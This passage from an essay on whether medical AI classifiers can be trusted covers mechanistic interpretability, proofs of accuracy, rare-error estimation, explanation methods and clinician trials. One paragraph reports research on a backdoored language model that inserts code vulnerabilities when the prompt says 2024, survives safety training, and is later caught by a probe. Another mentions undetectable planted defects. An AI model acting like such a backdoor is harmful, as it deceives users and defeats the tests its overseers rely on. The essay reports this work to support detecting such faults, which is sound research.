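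Medicine has a plausible example of an alien feature that tracks its category. In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, with an area under the curve of 0.97. Eye specialists hadn't known this was possible and couldn't do it themselves. It would be strange to call the network's judgements lucky just because specialists can't see what they depend on. People can check whether the pattern is stable, as they would for a visible feature, by testing the network on other cameras, in other countries and on patients with eye diseases. But without knowing what the pattern is, they can't use their knowledge of eyes to predict which of those tests the network will fail.

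## What mechanistic understanding would add

If eye specialists knew how the retina network classifies a photograph as "male" or "female", they might be able to predict which cameras would cause errors, estimate how often it makes mistakes too rare to appear in a test, and fix a fault without training a new network. They can't do these things with only a tally of its right and wrong answers. So far, researchers have only partly achieved each of them, mostly in networks much simpler than those used in hospitals.

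### Extending a result to new conditions

A classifier's good record could reflect a general law or a coincidence, and the tally of correct judgements would look the same either way. Gases expand when heated at constant pressure, and chemists expect the next gas they test to do the same. But if every member of a town's school board happens to be bald, nobody expects the next member to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use a similar pair of examples in *Evaluating Explanations* to distinguish general laws from coincidences.

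In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing a causal claim in medicine takes evidence of a mechanism as well as evidence of a correlation. Each makes up for a weakness in the other. Two things can be correlated because a third causes both, and a real mechanism can have no overall effect because another cancels it. Exercise burns energy, for example, but it also makes people hungry, so knowing that it burns energy doesn't tell anyone whether it will make them thinner.

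Critics reply that good figures are sometimes enough without a known mechanism. In Vienna in 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors wash their hands in chlorinated lime before they attended births, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply. Nobody could yet explain this in terms of germs, and many of his colleagues rejected his conclusion, but it seems strange to say that the doctors should have waited for an explanation before washing their hands. Semmelweis did, however, have some evidence of a mechanism. A colleague had died of a very similar illness after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy, which suggested that something from corpses was causing the disease.

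In 2011 Phyllis Illari made Russo and Williamson's proposal easier to defend by pointing out that it concerns what the evidence is evidence *of*, not how people got it. An experiment done entirely from outside a classifier can therefore provide evidence of a mechanism. For example, an engineer who covers the cloudy patch on an X-ray and sees *p* fall has learned something about how the state of the lung leads to the label. If the proposal applies to classifiers, it supports asking for this kind of evidence, but not for a complete account of the weights.

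In 2008, Daniel Steel proposed a more specific use for knowledge of mechanisms. Aflatoxin, a poison from mould that grows on nuts and grain, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice, and toxicologists want to know which animal is the better guide to people. If they first had to know the whole mechanism in people, they would not need the animals. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. He thinks researchers can escape it by tracing the mechanism in the animal and then comparing it with people only at the stages where a difference is likely and would affect the outcome. For aflatoxin, such comparisons suggest that people are more like rats than mice.

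A network has the same weights in every hospital that installs it, but the patients, the scanners and the software that prepares the images vary. A hospital that understood how the network computes its judgements could work out which of these differences to measure. Suppose the X-ray classifier judges haze by comparing the brightness of the lung with that of the heart's shadow. A hospital with a new scanner could check on twenty images whether the scanner preserves this contrast, without knowing the patients' diagnoses. If the contrast changes, the hospital has reason to distrust the earlier reliability results before anybody is harmed. Even if the scanner passes this check, the hospital still has to count how often the classifier is right.

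An engineer could discover the role of the heart's shadow by altering images, but only if she thought to test it. Looking inside a network can suggest features that nobody had thought of. Early in 2026, Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, reported that a network for detecting Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood relied largely on the fragments' lengths. Doctors who know this can ask what else changes those lengths, such as another illness or the way a laboratory stores its samples.

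A network's behaviour may also depend on something that never varies in its tests. Barez and colleagues describe a language model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Tests set in 2023 would not have revealed the problem, however many were run. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but later researchers trained a simple classifier to detect the trigger from the model's internal activity, with an area under the curve above 0.99.

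The example supports mechanistic understanding less than it seems to. The later researchers found a correlate of the trigger, which is not yet a mechanism by Barez and colleagues' definition, and they knew what kind of defect to look for. Anyone who typed "2024" into the model would also have found the defect. But the experiment shows that a model's internal activity can contain evidence that its tests don't reveal.

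Barez and colleagues think people need mechanistic methods most for problems of this sort, such as finding hidden intentions or verifying that a model lacks some ability. A test can show that an ability is present, but failing to find it doesn't show that it is absent. This is a good argument for complete understanding but a much weaker one for partial understanding because, as they point out, a search that covers 30% of a network's computations also reveals little about the other 70%. They leave open whether people would still need mechanistic understanding if they could guarantee a system's safety another way. They consider it indispensable in the near term, mainly because it can help diagnose failures that behavioural tests miss.

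### Proving that a small network is accurate

Sometimes a mechanistic account can replace part of a test. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers, simple versions of the networks behind today's language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They worked out how the networks did this and used that account to prove a minimum accuracy for them. There are only 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences of four numbers, so the researchers could also run every one and find the exact accuracy. It averaged 99.92% across 151 networks, which differed only in the random numbers that training started from.

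In this account, the network gives each number in the sequence a weight, and each increase of 1 in the number multiplies the weight by about 3.4. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their weights, so it usually outputs the largest. Gross and colleagues worked this out by examining one network and confirmed it with measurements on all 151. Another part of the computation depended on the order of the numbers, but accuracy hardly changed when the researchers switched off its influence on the weights.

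They also found that the copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, so a network may go wrong when all four numbers are that small. Only about 0.01% of sequences are like this, so a random test of 1,000 would probably not include one. The networks were wrong on 0.08% of sequences on average, though, so this weakness can't explain all their mistakes.

To turn the account into a proof, the researchers assumed that whatever it leaves unexplained takes the most harmful values. If the network would still give the right answer under that assumption, its actual answer must be right. The account also reduces the number of sequences to check. For the sequence 17, 52, 8, 30, the researchers need to check only simpler ones with the same largest and last numbers, such as 17, 52, 17, 30 and 8, 52, 8, 30. If the network is right on all of these, it must be right on the original, because its output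 is in effect a weighted average.

Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies. One runs every sequence, one uses the simpler sequences, and the other 100 are variants that use more of the account to save more work. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
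| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use most of the account | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but without separating averages from small variations | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy takes about four million times less arithmetic than the first and proves almost as much. The last two take about the same amount of arithmetic, but one proves twice as much because it makes better use of the fact that some parts of the computation hardly vary. The shorter proofs generally relied on more understanding, which the researchers measured by counting the quantities that each proof left unexplained. They counted about a billion when they ran every sequence and about 8,000 in the third strategy.

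The accuracy that a proof could establish also depended on how well the account fitted the network. Proofs of the same length tended to establish a higher accuracy for networks that followed the rule about larger numbers more closely. In one group of proofs, how closely the network followed the rule accounted for about 41% of the variation. The researchers suggest grading explanations by the bounds they yield, since an account that misdescribes the network will yield a poor one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who compare four interpretability methods by standards from the philosophy of science, also consider compact proofs promising. Their opinion isn't completely independent, because Jaburi contributed to one of the proofs.

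Counting mistakes on a random sample still gives a better accuracy figure for these networks. A test of 10,000 sequences would typically find about eight mistakes, which supports an accuracy above 99.8%. The proofs' bounds don't depend on which sequences are sampled, but most people who wanted to know how often the network is right would choose the test.

The proofs also become much harder to find for bigger networks. Any account of a network leaves small errors, and a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. If each of a hundred layers shifted a result by one unit up or down at random, the total shift would typically be about ten units, but the proof would have to allow for a hundred. The gap is wider still when errors multiply. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with a one-layer network. When they approximated three of its matrices separately, the worst-case error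 was so much larger than the real one that the proof established nothing useful. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation, at least for people, of why such errors don't build up.

A better proof technique wouldn't solve a further problem with an X-ray classifier, which is that nobody can define pneumonia in terms of pixels or write down how probable each possible X-ray is. The researchers avoided this problem because "the largest of four numbers" has an exact definition and they could specify that every sequence was equally likely. A theorem about the X-ray classifier would have to begin with assumptions about patients, and people would have to check those by looking at patients.

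### Estimating rare mistakes from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded Gross and colleagues' project, is trying to avoid the worst-case assumption. It wants estimates that are usually close to the truth, even without proof that they must be. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes ARC's goal of calculating a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as anyone could by running it on random inputs for the same length of time. If the output is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the average output is the error rate.

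ARC illustrates the appeal of mechanistic understanding with a warning that goes off only when three conditions hold at once, each of which holds for one input in a million. If people can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, they can calculate that the warning goes off for one input in 10¹⁸. They would need about three million runs to estimate the three separate rates, but about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate the warning's rate by counting warnings. The calculation is only as reliable as the evidence for independence. If the conditions tend to occur together, as the failures of separately written programs may, the true rate could be far higher.

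ARC calls its hypothesis the *matching sampling principle*. To state it, divide the network's input into two parts, *c* and *x*. For each *c*, let *m*(*c*) be the network's true average output over all *x*, and let *v*(*c*) be the variance of that output. The principle says that for every network architecture there is an estimating procedure *G*, and for every setting *θ* of the weights there is an explanation *π*, at most a fixed multiple of the length of *θ*, such that for every tolerance *ε* > 0:

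1. *G* takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/*ε*² times.
2. The average over *c* of (*G*(*θ*, *π*, *c*, *ε*) − *m*(*c*))² is at most *ε*² times the average over *c* of *v*(*c*).
3. *G* is mechanistic.

The second condition sets the error at the level expected from averaging 1/*ε*² random runs. The input has two parts because, if *G* had to estimate only one number, the explanation could just contain that number. With many possible values of *c*, the explanation is too short to list all the answers, so it has to contain something more general about the network.

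ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose the explanation contains no reason to expect an output other than 0, and *G* runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Someone reasoning from samples would estimate the average output as 1. A mechanistic procedure would return 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the explanation connects those 100 inputs with the others. It can return 1 only if the explanation includes a reason why the output is always 1. A hospital that expects its classifier to succeed on future patients because it succeeded on past ones is also reasoning from samples.

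The principle alone wouldn't solve the problem of rare mistakes. With 1,000 runs and a mistake that happens once in a million, a procedure that always answered "zero" would meet the second condition, since its squared error would be a trillionth and the condition allows about a billionth. ARC hopes that a mechanistic method able to match sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained networks. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the principle.

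The principle also wouldn't give anybody an explanation they could follow. ARC expects *π* to be in a formal language, perhaps as long as the network's list of weights and "as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". Only the procedure *G* needs to be able to use it. A doctor would rely on *G* much as she relies on a thermometer, and she would need reasons to think it is accurate. A mathematical proof could provide some, but in the version of the principle meant for trained networks, it would guarantee accuracy only on average over many training runs. ARC doesn't require *G* to check whether a particular explanation is true. Success would therefore give people a good estimate of rare errors, which is one thing they want from mechanistic understanding, but it wouldn't give them the understanding itself.

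In May 2026 ARC's researchers reached the goal for one class of networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks that alternate between multiplying by weights and applying a simple function. The weights are random, as they are before training begins, and the inputs follow a bell curve. The method starts with a description of the inputs as a whole, made up of averages, variances, correlations and more complicated relations among several values. It then calculates approximately how each layer changes this description, up to the output, without running any inputs through the network.

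For a network with *n* units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*² to reach a typical error of *ε*. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method takes time proportional to *n*/*ε*² if *n* is large, the number of layers is fixed, the required error is small enough, and the simple functions between layers are polynomials. In experiments with 256 units per layer and a more common function between layers, the method needed roughly 10 to 100 times less arithmetic than sampling for networks with four hidden layers. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the programs often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to make them fast.

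Wu and colleagues also tested their method on rare events, by changing the networks to output 1 if a certain value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 random runs. An event that rare would usually not happen at all in that many runs.

Hospitals use trained networks rather than networks with random weights, and trained networks remain an open problem. ARC explains that the method treats the distribution of values in each layer as roughly bell-shaped and tracks the simplest departures from that shape. Training can make particular complicated departures important, and the method would need information about which ones to track. ARC suspects that a program could update this information at every step of training, but so far it has only partial results for a network with two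 layers of weights, one of them trained. Wu and colleagues mention another obstacle that matters just as much for medicine. Their method needs a mathematical formula for the distribution of inputs, but for X-rays people have only a collection of examples.

On trained networks, an improved kind of sampling has so far done better than methods that use a model's internal activity. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares the two approaches on three small language models with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a model would produce a particular word or piece of a word, when the true rate was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model. One group of methods measured internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the rare outputs. The other used *importance sampling*, which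 means choosing inputs that make the rare output more likely and then correcting for that choice. Both were better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate.

ARC still expects to need something else for failures that nobody can trigger on purpose. If a program scrambles its input well enough, finding an input that produces a given output may be practically impossible, even though it is easy to calculate how often that output should occur. For failures people can find, a hospital can use a simple form of importance sampling. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a collapsed lung, and the hospital collects 300 X-rays of such patients from its archives. If the classifier recognises all 300, then by the 3/*n* bound it misses fewer than 1% of collapsed lungs, which is fewer than one miss per 100,000 patients overall. Ordinary testing would need 300,000 X-rays to support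 that figure. This method works only if the hospital knows which condition to worry about, and it covers only missed cases of that condition.

### Repairing a fault

Caruana's team could repair their readable pneumonia model by redrawing its graph for asthma, but a neural network has no such graph to redraw. In 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues tried something similar with a classifier that read short biographies and judged whether the person was a professor or a nurse. They deliberately trained it on biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so that gender predicted the label as well as profession did. They then proceeded roughly like this:

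1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks internal activity down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once.
2. They estimated which of these features had the most influence on the classifier's answer.
3. Someone looked at the texts that activated each influential feature and judged whether it had to do with gender or with profession.
4. They switched off the features that seemed to be about gender.

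Switching off those features raised the classifier's accuracy from about 62% to about 88% on new biographies in which gender and profession were unrelated. Retraining it with the features still off raised accuracy to about 93%, roughly the same as a classifier trained on balanced biographies from the start.

This result is impressive because the researchers made the repair without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors. Where such examples are easy to find, retraining on them is simpler and works just as well. The method is more useful when counterexamples are missing, as they often were for the early Covid classifiers. Marks and colleagues needed to know only which internal features mattered and what they responded to, not how the whole classifier worked, and they tested their understanding by switching those features off. Their success depended on somebody interpreting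 the features correctly, and it is hard to know how far to trust such interpretations.

Barez and colleagues describe a method, PISCES, that edits the weights themselves. It uses features of the same sort to find the weights associated with a chosen subject, such as biological toxins. PISCES reduced a language model's accuracy on the subject to near chance and left its general abilities largely intact, though certain prompts might still elicit some of the knowledge. Early methods for changing single facts in a model substantially damaged its other abilities, and later ones have done less damage.

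Researchers may locate a mechanism without being able to control it. Other parts of the network sometimes take over when researchers disable one, and Barez and colleagues warn that a repair can stop working on unfamiliar inputs without any sign. A repaired classifier therefore needs new tests. If the hospital runs the old and new versions on the same 3,000 X-rays and only 40 labels change, a radiologist can examine those 40 to check whether the repair worked as intended. The other 2,960 labels are unchanged, so any that were wrong before the repair are still wrong.

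All these methods depend on a fault leaving traces that people can find. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of classifier can plant defects that no one could find in a practical amount of time, either by querying the classifier or by inspecting its weights. A hospital that buys a classifier therefore also needs some reason to trust the people who trained it.

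## Whether explanations of classifiers can themselves be trusted

Suppose the supplier is honest and sends the hospital a heatmap with every X-ray. A separate program draws these maps after the network has been trained. For one patient labelled "pneumonia", the map is bright over the lower left lung, which reassures the doctor because she would have looked there too. The map could still misrepresent what the network does, even if the label is correct. Such a map is a *post-hoc explanation*, and its *faithfulness* is how accurately it represents what the classifier does.

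### The regress argument

Durán and Jongsma argue that such explanations can't provide the trust that people want from them. They imagine an algorithm *A* that classifies skin cancers and a second program *P* that relates *A*'s answers to the size, shape and colour of a mole. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. *P*'s account gives a doctor reason to trust *A* only if she has reason to think the account is correct.
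2. All she has is *P*'s output, such as a heatmap or a decision tree. *P* may have ignored important variables, and its output would look just as convincing if it had.
3. To justify her belief in the account, somebody would have to make *P* transparent as well, which would take a third program, and then a fourth.
4. So transparency only moves the problem from *A* to *P*.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, call this the "algorithm regress". They say their computational reliabilism avoids the regress because nobody has to look inside the algorithm.

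Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, separates two worries. One is that *P* is itself a black box, but many explanation methods are simple procedures that anyone can follow. The other is that people may fully understand *P* and still not know whether its account of *A* is correct. He thinks this second worry applies to some methods, but he sees no regress in principle. For example, if a method finds the smallest change to an X-ray that alters the label, anyone can make that change and see whether the label changes. He also says that heatmaps correctly represent part of what an algorithm does, but this is not true of some of them.

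The third step in the regress is the weak one. A doctor can have reason to believe *P* without seeing inside it if *P* has a good record. An engineer could test *P* on a hundred classifiers that she has built to rely on a marker in the corner, and count how often it identifies the marker. This concedes something to the reliabilist, since people would then trust explanations because of reliability evidence. But explanations can still be useful, just as doctors learn from blood tests that they trust because of their record.

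In practice, it is hard to measure how often explanations of a classifier are correct. A hospital can compare a classifier's labels with confirmed diagnoses, but there is usually no confirmed explanation to compare a heatmap with, because researchers use heatmaps when they don't already know how the network works.

Maya Krishnan argues in "Against Interpretability" (2020) that people seldom need explanations. Buijsman reports that she treats interpretability as a means to several ends and looks for other means to each. In her view, reliability can justify belief in a classifier's output, and people can look for discrimination by examining outcomes and training data. If a classifier and a doctor disagree, it helps to know which features each used, and people can find out which ones the classifier used by testing it, without following its steps.

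Buijsman agrees with much of this but doubts that it covers individual cases. A program can flag an unusual X-ray but can't determine whether the classifier handled it sensibly. When two radiologists disagree about an image, they ask each other for reasons, and a list of features is a poor substitute. He suspects it is partly an empirical question whether people spot more mistakes when they understand why a system gave its answer, and several trials have since tested this.

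### When several methods agree

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) develops the idea that several explanations might support one another even if none can establish its own reliability. Scientists often use this idea when they measure the same thing with different instruments. If instruments with different weaknesses give the same reading, the reading probably doesn't come from a defect in one of them.

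Schuster and Boge make two demands. First, different methods with the same aim should give nearly the same explanation of the same judgement. If *X*(*z*) is one method's explanation of case *z*, and *Y*(*z*) is another's, translated into the same format, the distance between them should be below some tolerance. Second, one method's explanation of a case should differ from another method's explanation of a very different case. Otherwise the methods might agree only because they always produce the same picture.

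Second, each method must explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently, though different cases occasionally do have the same explanation. Schuster and Boge want researchers to check this for each method before comparing methods, because agreement between bad methods gives little reason to trust their explanations.

Popular methods for explaining classifiers often fail. LIME and SHAP are two of the best known. LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's answers around one case, and SHAP divides the score for a case among its features. Schuster and Boge cite studies in which the two rarely agreed. They also mention an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog looked nearly identical, although one was supposed to show the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a flute.

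Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence if the methods make the same mistakes. Suppose two methods each pick the most important of ten features, and each is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and evenly spread, they will be right in about 98% of the cases where they agree. If instead both methods pick the same sharp edge in a fifth of the images, whatever the network is using, each could still be right 70% of the time overall, but they would be right in only 75% of the cases where they agree.

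So the reply to the regress argument succeeds in part. Disagreement shows that at least one explanation is wrong or incomplete, and agreement between independent methods is some evidence of faithfulness. But establishing that the methods are independent requires cases where the right explanation is known. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, and say that nobody has yet measured how strongly passing their checks correlates with being correct.

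### Randomising the weights

One way to test a method without knowing the right explanation is to damage the classifier and see whether the explanation changes. In "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained to classify photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map of what it relies on should change.

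Maps from a method called guided backpropagation hardly changed after the researchers randomised the network's later layers. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a neural network. Two other methods multiply their results by the image, so the outline of the object remained visible whatever the weights were. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, so there was nothing real to learn, yet some of the maps still looked plausible.

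These results were mixed, although Schuster and Boge read them as a failure for most heatmaps. The simplest method, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed. So did Grad-CAM, which is closely related to the method behind CheXNet's heatmaps. In 2021 Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued that the experiment's images and tasks, rather than the methods, might explain some of the failures.

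Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method describes the network correctly, because the test can only expose methods that ignore the network. A program that used a network's weights to generate a pattern of random dots would pass, since new weights would give new dots, even though the dots would explain nothing about the network.

### Planting a shortcut

Planting a known fault in a network is a more demanding test of explanations. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a signal (a hospital tag, a stripe or a slight blur) that went with one of the categories. They confirmed that the networks relied on the signal, so they knew part of the right explanation. Then they asked whether someone who didn't know about the signal could have discovered it from the explanations.

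In tests, heatmaps, methods that measure a network's sensitivity to a chosen concept, and methods that list the training images with the most influence on a judgement were all ineffective at revealing a planted signal when the user didn't know what to look for. A planted blur was especially hard to detect. This isn't surprising for heatmaps, because a blur covers the whole image and a heatmap can only show where something is. Heatmaps also sometimes made it look as if a network relied on the planted signal when it didn't.

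The lettering on the Covid X-rays was easier for heatmaps to reveal because it is visible and in one place. These methods did worst when no particular shortcut was suspected, which is when a hospital most needs an explanation. If it already suspects a shortcut, it can test for it directly.

In 2024 Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a network would behave if its input changed. Their proof does not show that this always happens. Oh (2024) reports in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that the same researchers found methods designed for a specific task, such as altering the input in relevant ways, much more dependable.

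### Intervening on internal parts

Researchers who study mechanisms test their explanations by changing the network's internal activity. Suppose an engineer thinks one group of units in the X-ray classifier detects haze. She runs a hazy X-ray and a clear one, then runs the clear one again with those units set to the values they had for the hazy one. If her explanation is right, *p* should rise. She can also run the hazy X-ray with the units set to their values for the clear one, or keep only the parts of the network included in her explanation and see whether they reproduce the full network's answers.

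These tests are better evidence than a heatmap because they test a prediction that could fail, but they can still mislead. Joseph Miller and colleagues found in 2024 that the score of a proposed mechanism can depend heavily on how researchers switch off the rest of the network, for instance whether they set it to zero or to its average activity. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that changing internal activity can activate a normally inactive pathway. The output then changes as predicted, although the network doesn't normally work that way.

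More than one explanation of the same classifier may also pass an engineer's tests. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks that compute simple logical functions and were small enough to search thoroughly for possible explanations. They found different sets of parts that reproduced the same behaviour, and different algorithms that matched the same network under intervention. If this happens in a network of a few units, an engineer who finds an explanation of a large classifier that passes her tests can't assume it is the only one.

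### Sparse autoencoders and probes

Sparse autoencoders and probes have received most of the recent attention among methods for reading a network's internal activity. Researchers used a sparse autoencoder's features to repair the classifier that confused gender with profession. The detector for the hidden "2024" trigger was a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to detect one chosen property from the network's activity.

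Sparse autoencoders performed poorly in several tests in 2025. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared them with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks, including tasks with few examples, wrong labels or a change in the data. The autoencoders sometimes did better on individual tasks, but adding them to a set of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement. When researchers at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful requests to a language model, a probe on the model's raw activity was nearly perfect, while probes on autoencoder features did worse on unfamiliar kinds of request. The team announced it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

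The features may not even belong to the network. Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the idea of Adebayo's first test to autoencoders by training them on language models with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well on the usual automatic measures of interpretability as those from trained models. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data with different random starting points, and for one large autoencoder only about 30% of the features reappeared.

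In 2026, Anton Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features, while still accounting for 71% of the variation in the data. On real language models, the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with a simple baseline, versions in which important parts were fixed at random. The random versions scored almost as well for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and for classifying texts (0.69 against 0.72). So a high score on such measures is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found what the network uses.

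Depending on the researchers' settings, an autoencoder may find one broad feature or several narrow ones, and there is no agreed way to choose between them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that there may be no single right way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real mechanism, and choose the level that helps with the problem at hand. This is a good answer to the complaint that features come in different sizes, but it doesn't address the problem that features can look just as convincing when the network's weights are random.

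Kenny Peng and colleagues suggested in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. That would explain many of the bad results, because in most of the comparisons the autoencoders had to detect something the researchers had already named and could train a probe to find. A hospital might use an autoencoder to suggest what its classifier could be responding to, then test each suggestion by altering X-rays or switching features off, and use the test results as evidence.

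Probes have a different weakness, because they can detect information that a network contains but doesn't use. A probe might read a patient's sex from the pneumonia classifier's activity even though removing that information would change no labels. Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested this with language models in 2021 by removing properties from the internal activity. They found that a probe's success at detecting a property did not predict how much the model's performance fell when that property was removed. A powerful probe can also learn a task by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 that researchers give the same probe a second task with random answers to see how much of its success comes from memorising.

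These problems matter less to someone who wants only a warning. Early in 2026, János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind described probes for detecting attempts to misuse the company's Gemini models. Earlier designs did badly when inputs were much longer than those in training, so the team changed the design, and Google now uses such probes in its products. The probes are themselves classifiers. The team judged them by counting their mistakes on new data, and did not need to explain how Gemini works to build or test them.

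### A faithful explanation of a reliable model

Suppose these problems were solved, and a hospital had a perfectly faithful explanation of a highly reliable classifier. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even then, no one would necessarily have learned how the disease works.

They describe a chain with three members. There is the real phenomenon *f*, a trained model *h* that approximates *f*, and an explanation *g* that approximates *h*. Researchers assess each link separately:

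1. To find out whether *h* is reliable, they compare its predictions with what actually happens. A good result gives them some reason to believe the predictions.
2. To find out whether *g* is faithful, they compare it with *h*. A good result gives them a correct description of the model.

Scientists often want a third thing, a justified claim about the causes or mechanisms behind *f*. Oh and Jin argue that the first two verdicts, however good, can't together justify such a claim, because the first concerns only outcomes, the second concerns only the model, and neither covers how the phenomenon is structured. They apply the same argument to accounts of a network's internal circuits, which are more detailed than heatmaps but still describe the network.

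Caruana's pneumonia model illustrates this, although Oh and Jin don't use it as an example. Its graphs were completely faithful to what it did and its predictions were accurate, but anyone who read the asthma graph as a fact about the disease would have been wrong. Greater accuracy or faithfulness would not have revealed the role of intensive care.

Oh and Jin accept that reliability is enough for prediction, and that a person may be justified in believing a model's output is approximately right without being able to explain why. Their argument is therefore less of a problem for a hospital that only wants correct labels than for a biologist who wants to discover causes. It still matters to the hospital when the model is used under new conditions. The explanation can only identify which feature to check, and the hospital needs knowledge of pneumonia, scanners and treatment to decide whether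 that feature will still indicate pneumonia.

### Explanations as fallible evidence

Two years earlier, Oh had defended post-hoc explanations as a source of scientific knowledge. He grants that they are only approximations, and that for most complex models, finding explanations that are both simple and guaranteed to be faithful would take an impractical amount of computation. But scientists use approximations all the time. He argues that explanations can contribute to knowledge if people state the explanations' limits and test the resulting hypotheses against the world. He also applies Durán's reliabilism to explanation methods, so that trust in a method depends on its record on the kind of problem at hand.

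Will Fleisher defends a similar view in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. He compares a post-hoc explanation to an idealised scientific model. Physicists learn about real slopes from models without friction, although all real slopes have some. Critics instead compare a post-hoc explanation to a person's invented excuse, because the program that produces the explanation works quite differently from the classifier.

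Comparing a heatmap to a physicist's frictionless model is helpful, but physicists know what their model leaves out and can usually estimate how much it matters. For example, a ball on a polished slope behaves nearly as the model predicts. A doctor looking at a heatmap normally doesn't know what it leaves out. The heatmap becomes more like the physicist's model once somebody has altered the X-ray and measured how much the classifier's output differs from what the heatmap suggests.

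Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that experts should verify the outputs of black boxes instead of trying to explain them. If an explanation were completely faithful, they reason, the classifier would no longer be a black box, and with any other explanation, people are relying on something that is unfaithful or whose faithfulness they don't know. They ask too much of explanations. "The label changes if you remove the marker" leaves out nearly everything the network does, but it is true and could be all the hospital needs to know.

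Oh's two papers are easier to reconcile than they may look. In the later one, explanations can still suggest hypotheses worth investigating if people bring in outside theory or evidence. On both views, a heatmap that highlights a chest tube gives a radiologist a reason to test the classifier on X-rays without tubes but doesn't justify skipping that test.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

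An explanation could also be useful simply by helping doctors notice when a classifier is wrong. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to judge from short case descriptions and chest X-rays whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary AI model, and others with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to find pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps.

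Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how this changed.

| Predictions from | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model did much more harm than the ordinary model did good. The heatmaps may have reduced this harm slightly, by an estimated 2 points or so, but the uncertainty ranged from a loss of nearly 3 points to a gain of about 7. About two thirds of the participants hadn't known that AI models could be systematically biased, so training might have made the heatmaps more useful. The participants were also reading cases online, and might have been more careful with real patients.

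In 2024, Drew Prinster and colleagues asked 220 physicians to judge chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. The system explained its advice either by highlighting the important part of the image or by showing similar images from earlier patients. When the advice was right, the physicians were right 92.8% of the time with highlighting and 85.3% with similar images. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%. Neither kind of explanation protected the physicians from bad advice, though the study doesn't show how they would have done with no explanation.

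In a more encouraging study, also from 2024, Julian Senoner and colleagues gave AI predictions to factory workers looking for defects in electronic products and to radiologists looking for lung lesions. Adding heatmaps improved the workers' performance by 7.7 percentage points and the radiologists' by 4.7, compared with predictions alone.

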